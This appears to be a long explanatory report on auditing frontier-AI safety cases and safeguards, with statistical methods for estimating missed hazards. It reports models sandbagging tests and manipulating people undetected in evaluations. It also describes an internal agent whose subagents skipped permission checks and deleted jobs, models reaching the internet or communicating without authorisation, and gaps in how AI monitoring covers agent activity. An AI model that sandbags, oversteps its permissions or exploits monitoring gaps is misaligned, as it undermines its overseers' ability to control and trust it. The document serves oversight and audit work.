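The first counter-case is that Google DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests. A model might sandbag, or perform badly on purpose. This is a particular problem for a test of situational awareness, because a model that realises it is being tested could choose to fail. The reviewers criticise the lack of "proof" that this didn't happen, which is too much to ask of any developer. They more reasonably object that Google DeepMind acknowledged the problem but reported no measures to deal with it.

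The second is about human oversight. The paper doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut the model down. AI agents can work faster than people can check their output, and many copies of one model may share the same flaw. In one of Google DeepMind's tests, models influenced people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. If AI agents help write the monitoring software, the oversight depends partly on the systems it is supposed to control.

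The third is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it. The reviewers looked in particular for control over changes to the model, independent checks of the testing software, managers with the authority to stop a release, and competent staff with a good safety culture.

This last counter-case shows what the format adds to a list of doubts. The reviewers attached each doubt to a claim in Google DeepMind's diagram, and none of the claims was about staff competence or who can veto a release.

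All three are arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion, not that the model will cause severe harm. A reader could accept all three and still think that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe.

### Credit and response

The reviewers praise Google DeepMind for making a clear claim, designing thoughtful tests and releasing them publicly. They find its paper more open about its structure and weaknesses than most public arguments for deploying a frontier model. Their appendix lists 20 doubts about the argument. Google DeepMind had already raised ten of them, but had not resolved those ten or explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field and worry that public criticism could discourage companies from publishing safety cases.

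Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but it does not appear to have published a reply. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published about a week before the review, made changes that address some of the same concerns. It sets a threshold for stealth and situational awareness at which Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Stealth now means getting around "basic oversight mechanisms", a much lower bar than matching the most skilled humans. Google will periodically assess the risk from models that reach this threshold, including from their high-risk internal uses. The two documents were published too close together to credit the review with these changes.

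Some of the criticism still applies. Google requires a safety case only at a higher set of thresholds, so a model could reach the new threshold without one. If a model reaches no threshold, Google deems the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning generalizes the first branch of the 2025 argument, and it has the same weakness if a deployment can supply capabilities the model lacks. Google tries to test models with the kind of software they will be used with, which reduces the problem.

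Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on threat models for loss of control, the scope of the assessment and its key assumptions. The reviewers had asked for more detail on all three.

### Missing or unpublished

The reviewers had little access to Google DeepMind, which is the review's main limit. They could see that it had not published a hazard log, but could not tell whether it had one. They write that if the hazard-analysis documents exist, they did not have access to them. In the colours that Johnson's analysts used, the hazard log should stay blue, for "more information needed", instead of turning red.

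The limit affects only some of the findings. Anyone can see from the paper that it leaves "severe harm" undefined, that nine of the eleven tests are much alike, and that the premise about people has little support. An internal document might fix these problems, but the published argument would still be incomplete. Only someone with internal access can find out whether Google DeepMind has a shutdown procedure or a manager who can stop a release. METR had more access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

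Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give reviewers a description of the system and its setting, a hazard log, the details of each test, and the conditions under which the safety case would no longer hold. They also recommend naming the company as the author, because it is responsible for the release and because people are uncomfortable criticising named individuals or being criticised by them.

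They suggest that a company with good reason to keep a document secret should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Outsiders would still have to take the company's word for what they couldn't see, but they would know which documents to ask for.

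## Checking that safeguards operate everywhere they should

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked mainly from a published paper, so they could not check whether the safeguards the case relied on were running. An auditor with access to a company's records can check this, and may find that a safeguard works well on everything that reaches it but that some of the system's activity never reaches it. The Volvo in Tempe had this kind of coverage gap, because its emergency braking worked when a person was driving but not when the computer was.

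### The direction of testing

Financial auditors face the same problem when they check whether a company has recorded all its debts. Suppose a company owes money on 500 bills but has entered only 450 of them in its accounts. An auditor who asks to see the bill behind each entry in the accounts could find a genuine bill for all 450 and still not learn about the other 50. To find those, she has to start from something other than the accounts, such as the payments the company made in the weeks after the year ended, and check whether the accounts included each debt.

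In "vouching", auditors work from the accounts back to the documents to check whether the recorded debts are real. "Tracing" goes the other way and shows whether the accounts are complete.

An auditor who samples from a safeguard's own records can test only how well it handled the activity it covered. To find activity that bypassed it, she needs a complete activity record that doesn't depend on the safeguard. Similarly, the PCAOB requires auditors who rely on a list the company prepared for them to test whether the list is complete, or to test the controls that keep it complete.

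### Refunds that bypassed the filter

In an earlier test, the refund agent's auditor showed only that the agent's log was complete for e-mails. She took a week of the agent's decisions from the e-mail inbox and found each one recorded correctly in the log, but she concluded that the log was complete for all decisions.

She now asks the payment service for its ledger, which lists 12,000 refunds paid by the agent over several months. The agent's log for the same period lists 10,800. The retailer had added a chat window to its website, and the agent also pays refunds to customers who use it. The engineers had attached the filter and the log to the e-mail inbox, so the 1,200 refunds requested by chat bypassed both. The $100 cap still applied because it is enforced at the point where the agent sends its payments, and every refund has to pass through that point.

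She could have found the gap with a fairly small sample. If she draws 60 refunds at random from the ledger and looks for each one in the log, each has a 90% chance of being there. She will miss the gap only if all 60 are there, which has a probability of 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. If she draws her sample from the log instead, she will find a payment for every entry and miss the gap, even if she checks all 10,800 entries.

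Sample size does matter when she draws her sample from the ledger. If only 120 of the 12,000 refunds had bypassed the log, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 55% of the time. Since both records are electronic, she can skip sampling and have a program search the log for every payment number in the ledger. The program should match individual payments, not just compare totals. If the log also contained 1,200 refunds that the agent had approved but the payment service had rejected, both records would total 12,000 even though some payments were missing from the log.

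The ledger has its own limits. It has no entry for a customer whose request the agent refused, so the auditor needs a different starting point for each kind of omission:

| Starting record | Record to search | What the comparison can find |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | The payment ledger | Refunds that the agent approved but the customer never received |
| The payment ledger | The agent's log | Refunds paid without a log entry |
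| Customers' messages from every channel | The agent's log | Requests that the agent refused or ignored without recording them |

The two records also have to be independent. If the retailer produced its ledger by copying the agent's log, the two would match even though both left out the chat refunds. The auditor should ask how each record is made and whether one fault could affect both.

Coverage gaps often affect a whole route into a system, so she should also list the routes and test at least one refund from each. Testing a single chat refund would have revealed this gap. Her list might omit a route, but refunds made through it would still appear in the ledger.

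### Design and operation

The missing filter on the chat window could be what the PCAOB calls a deficiency in design or a deficiency in operation, depending on what the retailer specified in its design document. If the retailer specified a filter for incoming e-mails, the filter worked as intended, and the design is deficient because it doesn't cover chat. If it specified a filter for every customer message, the design was sound, and the deficiency is in operation because an engineer failed to connect the chat window.

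The retailer has to connect the filter in either case. After a design failure, it should also look for other places where the designers assumed that customers only send e-mails. After an operating failure, it should also find out why nobody noticed that the filter was disconnected, and whether the same thing has happened elsewhere.

The auditor tests the design of the safeguards differently from their operation. To test the design, she follows one refund from the customer's message to the bank payment, notes every safeguard it passes, and asks whether those safeguards would be enough if they all worked. Financial auditors call this a walkthrough. To test the operation, she needs evidence from the whole period, because a safeguard that works on the day she visits may have been off in March. Testing the design first makes sense because proving that an inadequate safeguard ran all year has little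 value.

### Coverage gaps at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a coverage gap on a much larger scale. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

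According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they flagged. A reviewer of the flagged exchanges would therefore have seen none from the affected platforms, and might have concluded that the contractors were behaving well. An auditor who listed every platform and sent one forbidden test request through each could have found that no classifier blocked the requests on the affected platforms.

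Anthropic had kept transcripts of some of the exchanges, which gave it a record that did not depend on the classifiers. It had a model search them. The search flagged 62 transcripts that did not come from authorised attempts to test the safeguards, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. (How reassuring this is depends on how much misuse the search would have caught.)

In another incident described on the blog, Anthropic had no such record. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging the employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring did not cover it. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Staff discovered the unmonitored agents only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic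 believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers.

A company can also leave activity out when it investigates an incident. In July, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which they believed a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, they found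 a set they had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

The omission also affected the reported dates. Anthropic had first reported that the earliest incidents dated to April, but the fourth took place in January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A program looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the program flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

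Records of network traffic would provide another check, because they list connections to the internet whether or not anyone kept the right transcripts. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks about the network logs and whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July. The letter also mentions that a team at OpenAI had observed unauthorised communication by models in late May, but nobody escalated it as significant.

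### Monitoring the AI that staff use

These incidents involved models that a company's own staff or contractors were using or testing. Such models may be more capable than those customers can buy and may run with fewer safeguards. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside assessments have largely left out the risks from using a model inside the company before release.

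Anthropic monitors its internal AI use, but checks some kinds much more closely than others. Its monitors are AI models that review activity afterward. According to the blog, one of them checks every response from common agent software in which the model reasons at length. Another checks 25% of the more consequential actions taken by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, and about 0.02% of everything else. The system sends around 50 cases a week to researchers for review.

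A low sampling rate can catch behaviour that happens often, but it will usually miss something rare. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions in the traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%. If the monitor picks actions independently at random, the probability that it checks none of the 100 is 0.998^100, or about 82%. Sampling is still better than no coverage, since an agent that kept misbehaving would probably appear in the sample eventually, but it is poor protection against a single action that does serious damage.

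OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, October 2026) reported that when outside evaluators began a review in July, the monitoring did not cover training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

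### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October, METR examined one part of Anthropic's argument that its safeguards and other protections were enough. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. The three METR researchers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves.

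Anthropic argues mainly that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. It separately claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient" or, in effect, that it has not overlooked an important way for harm to occur.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or Anthropic's alignment training. They judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

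METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as the models improve, as will Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, so safety will depend more on the safeguards.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to the blog, the public report does disclose that the monitoring doesn't reach all use of AI agents and can be disabled in simple ways. It omits the details to keep them out of search engines and the data used to train future models. This is sensible, because a model could learn from the details how to avoid being monitored. But it means that the public can learn that there are gaps but can't judge how bad they are.

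Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply. It has separately announced deeper access for independent evaluators, which came too late for this review.

METR had that deeper access when it examined another part of the same report, on the risks from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's February report, found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. For the August report, METR received the private version and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the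 risk had been low in July and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The greater access came with more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers must still trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, but they know which conclusions depend on it.

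### The access an auditor needs

A company can prove that a safeguard exists by showing the auditor one example, but to confirm that one is missing, the auditor must be able to look everywhere it might be. If the company chooses which records she sees, the gap may be in the ones it left out. A company can omit records without being dishonest, as happened with Anthropic's incomplete list of transcripts.

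Gomez and colleagues divide the information that an auditor might use into four kinds. Each can reveal a different sort of omission at the retailer:

| Kind of information | Example at the retailer | What the auditor could find missing |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: policies and organisation charts | The list of who is responsible for the agent | Anyone with the authority to stop it |
| Procedural: designs and internal reports | The design document for the filter | Any mention of chat messages |
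| Operational: interviews, incident records and test results | A conversation with support staff | Reports of complaints that never reached a manager |
| Technical: logs, code and monitoring systems | The payment ledger and the agent's log | Log entries for 1,200 refunds |

An auditor who receives only policies and designs can identify safeguards missing from those documents, but she can't establish that the specified safeguards cover everything. To do that, she needs the technical records and the settings that control each safeguard, including any list of exemptions, because a single setting can disable a safeguard for thousands of people.

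Companies have good reasons to limit this access. An auditor with a copy of the logs could leak customers' messages or trade secrets, and details of a safeguard's weaknesses would help an attacker. Gomez and colleagues discuss compromises such as giving different auditors different levels of access, having them work in a secure "clean room", and limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve.

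A completeness check may be easier to allow than other audits, because the auditor needs a broad set of records but little detail about each. To find the chat refunds, she needs payment numbers and dates, not the customers' messages. An AI company could similarly let an auditor match a reference number for every model response against the monitoring records without showing her the text. She could even write the program and have the company run it, as long as she can verify that it ran on all the records. A limit on how many records she can retrieve would be a serious obstacle if it kept her from searching them all.

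When she can't get the access she needs, she should report that she could not check whether the safeguard covers everything.

### Internal audit

A company's internal auditors can look for these gaps without waiting for outsiders, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they are checking. But most of the companies in SaferAI's study did not mention internal audit in their frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to assign responsibility for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, and Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit as a way to meet this requirement.

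They divide its work at an AI company into three levels:

- *Model*: whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and whether classifiers block harmful answers.
- *System*: whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in practice.
- *Governance*: whether the board, the safety committees and the rules for releasing a model work as intended.

Coverage gaps are mostly a system-level problem. An audit of a model could show that a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests, but not that a whole platform runs without the classifier. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date quickly because new ways to trick models keep appearing, while logging and access controls change more slowly. They also think ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills needed to audit systems, whereas few people are qualified to audit models.

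The company also has to decide how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so around three could appear between annual audits. Anthropic's classifiers were off on its feedback platforms for eleven months, and annual audits could have left this undetected for nearly all of that time. More frequent audits take up more of the developers' time, but a company can automate some of the checks. For example, it could set the classifier to block a harmless test message, then have a program send that message through every platform each night and alert someone if it gets through.

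The main worry about internal auditors is their independence, since the company pays them. Gomez and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit for AI companies, who warned in 2024 that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founder. One compromise is for the company to employ a chief audit executive who hires outside specialists for particular audits, so that each specialist needs to see only the information for their part of the work. Gomez and colleagues based these proposals on auditing standards and published research, not on trials at an AI company, so it is unclear how well they would work in practice.

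### Reviews before staff can use a model

OpenAI has begun to require a decision before its own staff can use a new model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's introduction of safety cases and a review when a model moves from research to staff use, and again when it moves to release. This early review is valuable because a model can do harm inside a company before any customer has access to it. In a progress report, METR (June 2026) also argued that periodic assessments of the whole company are much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of a single model at its public release.

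Reviews can also fail to cover every model. An auditor who reads all of OpenAI's completed reviews will learn how carefully staff carried them out, but she won't find models that were never reviewed. She should start from the computing records, list every model that staff are running, and look for the review that allowed each one. She should list each version separately, because developers may continue training a model after its review, and staff may then be using a version that nobody has assessed.

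## Estimating how much a search has missed

When an auditor stops searching, she may have overlooked some missing safeguards. She can sometimes estimate how many, or how likely it is that there are any. The methods were first used on older problems, such as breaking codes and counting wild animals, and researchers have recently begun to use them on AI systems.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the refund agent's auditor thinks, before searching, that there is a 30% chance that a critical safeguard is missing. If one is missing, her search has an 80% chance of detecting the gap, but it finds nothing.

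Among 1,000 systems like this one, 300 would be missing a critical safeguard. Her search would find 240 of these gaps and overlook 60. It would also find nothing in the 700 systems that have no gap, so it would come back empty 760 times in total. If her search finds nothing, the chance that a safeguard is missing is therefore 60 out of 760, or about 8%.

This calculation is an example of Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. If *p* is the chance of a gap before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would find it, the chance of a gap after an empty search is:

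p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Search that finds nothing | Chance that it would miss a gap | Remaining chance of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| One search with a 30% detection rate | 70% | 23% |
| One search with an 80% detection rate | 20% | 8% |
| Two independent searches at 80% | 4% | Under 2% |
| The same 80% search twice, with the same blind spots | 20% | 8% |

The last two rows differ because a second search helps only if it might find what the first one missed, so a different method is better than repeating the same checklist. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared code reviews by AI models with the results of Snyk's own scanner, which checks code by fixed rules. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, found all the SQL-injection flaws on the scanner's list, but only 8% of the resource-limit flaws and none of the type-validation flaws. A second review by the same model might well have missed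 the same flaws. Because the list came from the scanner, these figures don't show what the scanner itself missed.

The result also depends on the starting probability, which is a judgement. A sceptic who starts at 60% will still be at 23% after a search with an 80% detection rate finds nothing. The auditor can avoid a dispute over the starting probability by reporting her detection rate and letting readers supply their own.

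*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI system. If a failure is rare, a test that doesn't find it can be very weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If a system fails with probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* independent tries is (1 − p)^N, the formula that *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses for repeated runs of one prompt. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 2,000 would pass a test of 520 random prompts about 77% of the time. Someone who put the chance of such a flaw at 30% before the test should still put it at 25% after the model passes.

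### Measuring the detection rate with planted omissions

The auditor needs some basis for claiming that her search would find 80% of gaps. Someone else could plant omissions and count how many she finds. In 1972, H. Mills of IBM proposed a similar test for software, which involved adding artificial defects to a program and seeing how many the testers found (recounted in Briand, El Emam and colleagues, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*).

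For the refund agent, a colleague could copy the retailer's documents and delete ten necessary safeguards, such as the rule about who restarts payments after a halt. The auditor would then search the copy without knowing what was missing. If she found eight of the ten, her estimated detection rate would be 80%.

Ten planted omissions is a small sample, so finding eight of them is compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97% (95% confidence interval). The remaining chance of a gap in the earlier example could then be from 1% to 19%. She would need many more planted omissions, probably spread over several audits, to narrow this range much.

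The planted omissions may also be easier to find than real ones. Briand and colleagues report that later writers found Mills's method inaccurate because engineers struggled to plant defects like those that occur naturally. The problem is probably worse for omissions, because a colleague can delete only a safeguard that somebody has already thought of, and the auditor may well think of it too. The test would be more realistic if it included omissions that earlier auditors had overlooked, such as the retailer's missing limit on refunds per order.

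The number of planted omissions can also affect the result. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues found in *MultiVulnBench* that language models are nearly perfect at finding a single security flaw in a file but miss a growing share as the number of flaws increases. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.3, now an old model, found 94% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 46% in files with nine. In Fu and colleagues' tests with deleted text, by contrast, models did worse when fewer lines were missing. The auditor can't assume that a rate measured on ten omissions also applies to one, so some of her test documents should contain only one omission.

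If nobody has tested her, she should be cautious about claiming 80%. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review which found that software inspections catch 57% of defects on average. At that rate, a search that finds nothing would leave a 16% chance of a gap instead of 8%.

### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. They later make a second catch and count the marked fish. If most of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, works the same way for two people who search a system separately.

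Suppose that one reviewer lists 20 hazards for the refund agent, another lists 15, and 12 hazards are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the hazards, then her 15 are 60% of the total, and the total is 25:

20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

Together, the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 hazards, so about two remain.

The calculation assumes that both reviewers searched the same system and worked independently, and that every hazard was equally easy to find. The first assumption would not have held for the two British defence contractors whose hazard lists Caseley and colleagues compared, because the contractors were designing different equipment.

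Shared training can break the second assumption. Suppose there really are 25 hazards, and the reviewers took the same safety course, which taught them to look for the same things. They still list 20 and 15 hazards, but now 14 are on both lists.

| | 12 hazards in common | 14 hazards in common |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by the two reviewers together | 23 | 21 |
| Estimated total | 25 | 21.4 |
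| Estimated number still to find | 2 | 0.4 |
| Actual number still to find | 2 | 4 |

The reviewers with the same training found fewer hazards, but their estimate suggests that they have almost finished.

The estimate can be just as misleading when the reviewers have never met, because some hazards are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 30 hazards. Each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average, each reviewer will list 19 hazards, and about 16 will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 22, almost exactly the number the reviewers have found between them, but about eight more remain, nearly all of them hard.

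Reviewers who use very different methods can cause the opposite error. If one studies the payment software and the other interviews support staff, they might both find only five of the same hazards, and the formula would give a total of 60. Using different methods helps the auditor find more omissions but makes the estimate of how many remain less accurate. The auditor could use two reviewers with the same method to make the estimate, then a third with another method to look for what they missed.

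### How accurate these estimates are

Software engineers have used capture-recapture on inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Briand and colleagues tested it on requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected and whose defects were already known. Most of the estimates were too low. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, but with four or more, the versions that accounted for some defects being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%.

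*A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) also found that at least four inspectors were needed, and that some formulas occasionally gave totals that were far too high. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute the low estimates to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience.

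El-Emam and Laitenberger examined the two-inspector case by simulating 48 situations with different combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. They recommended a formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which adjusts for small samples and still gives an answer when the lists have nothing in common. For the reviewers with 12 shared hazards, it gives:

(21 × 16 ÷ 13) − 1 = 24.8

Across the 48 situations, the median estimate from this formula ranged from exact to 93% too low, and was never too high. The researchers still found the formula useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again, since that requires only a rough idea of how much is left to find. It led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

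For an auditor with two reviewers, a high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate isn't enough reason to stop. Running one language model four times doesn't meet the four-inspector threshold, because the runs would miss many of the same problems.

### Counting actions that no log recorded

Capture-recapture has worked better on AI agents' logs, at least under the right conditions. The refund agent's auditor could find unlogged refunds because the payment service had a complete ledger. If there were no complete record, she could compare several incomplete ones.

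Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions through software that kept two activity logs. In the main experiment, Theodoro shut down the programs that delivered both logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so both logs lost entries during the same outage. A third record listed what the agents had changed or sent by the end of the session, but missed anything an agent had later undone or overwritten. A complete ledger supplied the true number of actions, but the estimate did not use it.

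Each run contained more than 300 actions, and on average about 7% of them were missing from all three records. Theodoro treated the two logs as one list and the end-of-session record as the other, then applied the formula used for the two reviewers. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, many of which occurred when the laptop running the experiment went to sleep or was low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%.

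When Theodoro left out the end-of-session record and compared only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true total in just 10 of the 277 runs. The outage had removed many of the same entries from both logs, which made them look more complete than they were, as with the two reviewers who took the same course.

The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that the end-of-session record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. An auditor has to find such problems by studying how the logs work, because she can't see them in the estimate.

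Theodoro also cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that uses capture-recapture to estimate the completeness of a language model's security audit of a web application. The preprint treats each way of looking at the application as a separate catch. This kind of audit is closer to a search for missing safeguards, although the preprint counts security findings of every kind.

### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

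If the auditor has only one list, such as the retailer's recorded incidents, she can still estimate how likely the next incident is to be of a new kind.

Suppose the retailer has 40 incident reports about its agent, and she sorts them by kind. Some kinds, such as refunds sent to an old bank account, appear many times. Six reports are each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%.

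This works because the next report is in much the same position as the last of the 40. If the 40 had arrived in a random order, the last one would have been new only if it was one of the six that match none of the others. The chance of that is 6 in 40, so the chance that the next report will be new is about the same.

This is the Good-Turing estimate. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later wrote about it.

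With 40 reports, the estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error can be as high as about 0.61 ÷ *n* for a sample of *n*. This corresponds to an error of about 12 percentage points for 40 reports, nearly as large as the estimate, and about one point for 4,000.

The estimate also depends on how she sorts the reports. If she decides that two of the six unique reports are the same kind, only four unique ones are left and the estimate falls to 10%. She should therefore settle her categories before calculating. She also needs the reports to be a fair sample of incidents. Customers complain about refunds they didn't receive but rarely about refunds they weren't owed, so the reports may contain few of the failures that cost the retailer money.

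If the retailer has had no incidents, she can sort the agent's ordinary decisions by kind instead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are each the only one of their kind. The next decision then has about a 2% chance of being a new kind. A failure unlike anything in the sample would be a new kind, so its chance should be no more than about 2%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this use of the estimate for test campaigns that have found no errors.

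### Deciding when to stop testing

A developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop only because the estimate was low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that remains valid however often the developer checks.

The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below 10%. Each session without one increases her money by 5%, and each session with one costs her 45% of it. If the chance is exactly 10%, she breaks even on average. If it is 10% or more, she has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. The developer can therefore stop when the gambler reaches $20 and be 95% confident that the chance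 is below 10%. Without any new kinds of failure, this would take 62 sessions.

Real systems can take much longer. Li and colleagues tried the full method on about 5,000 recorded sessions in which people used AI coding agents. A language model identified the failures, and the researchers sorted them into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure started at around 15% and fell slowly. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to confirm that this chance was below 10%.

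The researchers also tested a version in which a less reliable judge labels most of the sessions and a more accurate one checks a sample. This version needed 896 labels from the more accurate judge instead of 3,045, but it required 8,943 sessions.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how much harm a failure would do, so a developer could meet the 10% target and still have missed a rare but catastrophic failure. *Blind-Spot Mass* also uses the Good-Turing approach, to estimate how often a machine-learning system will encounter conditions for which it has too little data. Neither study estimates how many safeguards are missing, and one missing safeguard could allow many kinds of failure.

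### Changing systems and adversaries

All these calculations use the past to predict the future, so they can fail when the system changes. If the retailer installs a new model, the retailer's 40 incident reports and the auditor's 200 test e-mails will both be out of date. Li and colleagues' method requires that the chance of a new kind of failure never rises during testing. They write that without some limit on how this chance can change, the problem would be "hopeless", because past tests would provide no information about the next one.

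A developer can correct for a change in who uses the system if it knows how large the change is. Suppose that half of the retailer's test messages come from the chat window, but only 10% of real ones will. Li and colleagues' method can give each chat message a fifth of its normal weight and each e-mail almost twice its own. The method can't correct for a new channel that nobody has tested.

Adversaries are a harder problem because they don't choose their messages at random. Suppose one ordinary message in 10,000 contains wording that makes the agent pay a refund it shouldn't. A test of 3,000 random messages would miss this flaw about 74% of the time, and the retailer might reasonably decide that the risk from ordinary customers is small. But a fraudster who discovers the wording can use it in every message and share it with others.

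An adversary can also tamper with the evidence. When Theodoro simulated records in which forged entries made up 5% of the lines in all three, the interval never contained the true total. A company that wants to pass an audit could show both reviewers the same incomplete set of documents, and their lists would then agree because the same evidence was hidden from both.

Even without an adversary, an estimate covers only what the search could have found. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses related methods to estimate how many useful changes to a prompt a search has missed, and it limits its estimates to what the same search might find if it continued. A hazard that no reviewer could have imagined affects neither the length of the reviewers' lists nor the overlap between them, so the estimate doesn't include it. The auditor should therefore state which version of the system,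 search methods and kind of user each estimate applies to, for example "ordinary customers who wrote by e-mail in June".

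## Why a set of safeguards cannot simply be proved adequate

Suppose the retailer fixes every gap that the auditor has found in its refund agent. It then asks her to certify that the safeguards are adequate. That request combines three claims, and each needs a different kind of support:

- *Matching*: every hazard on the retailer's list has a safeguard.
- *Completeness*: the list includes every hazard that matters.
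- *Sufficiency*: together, the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

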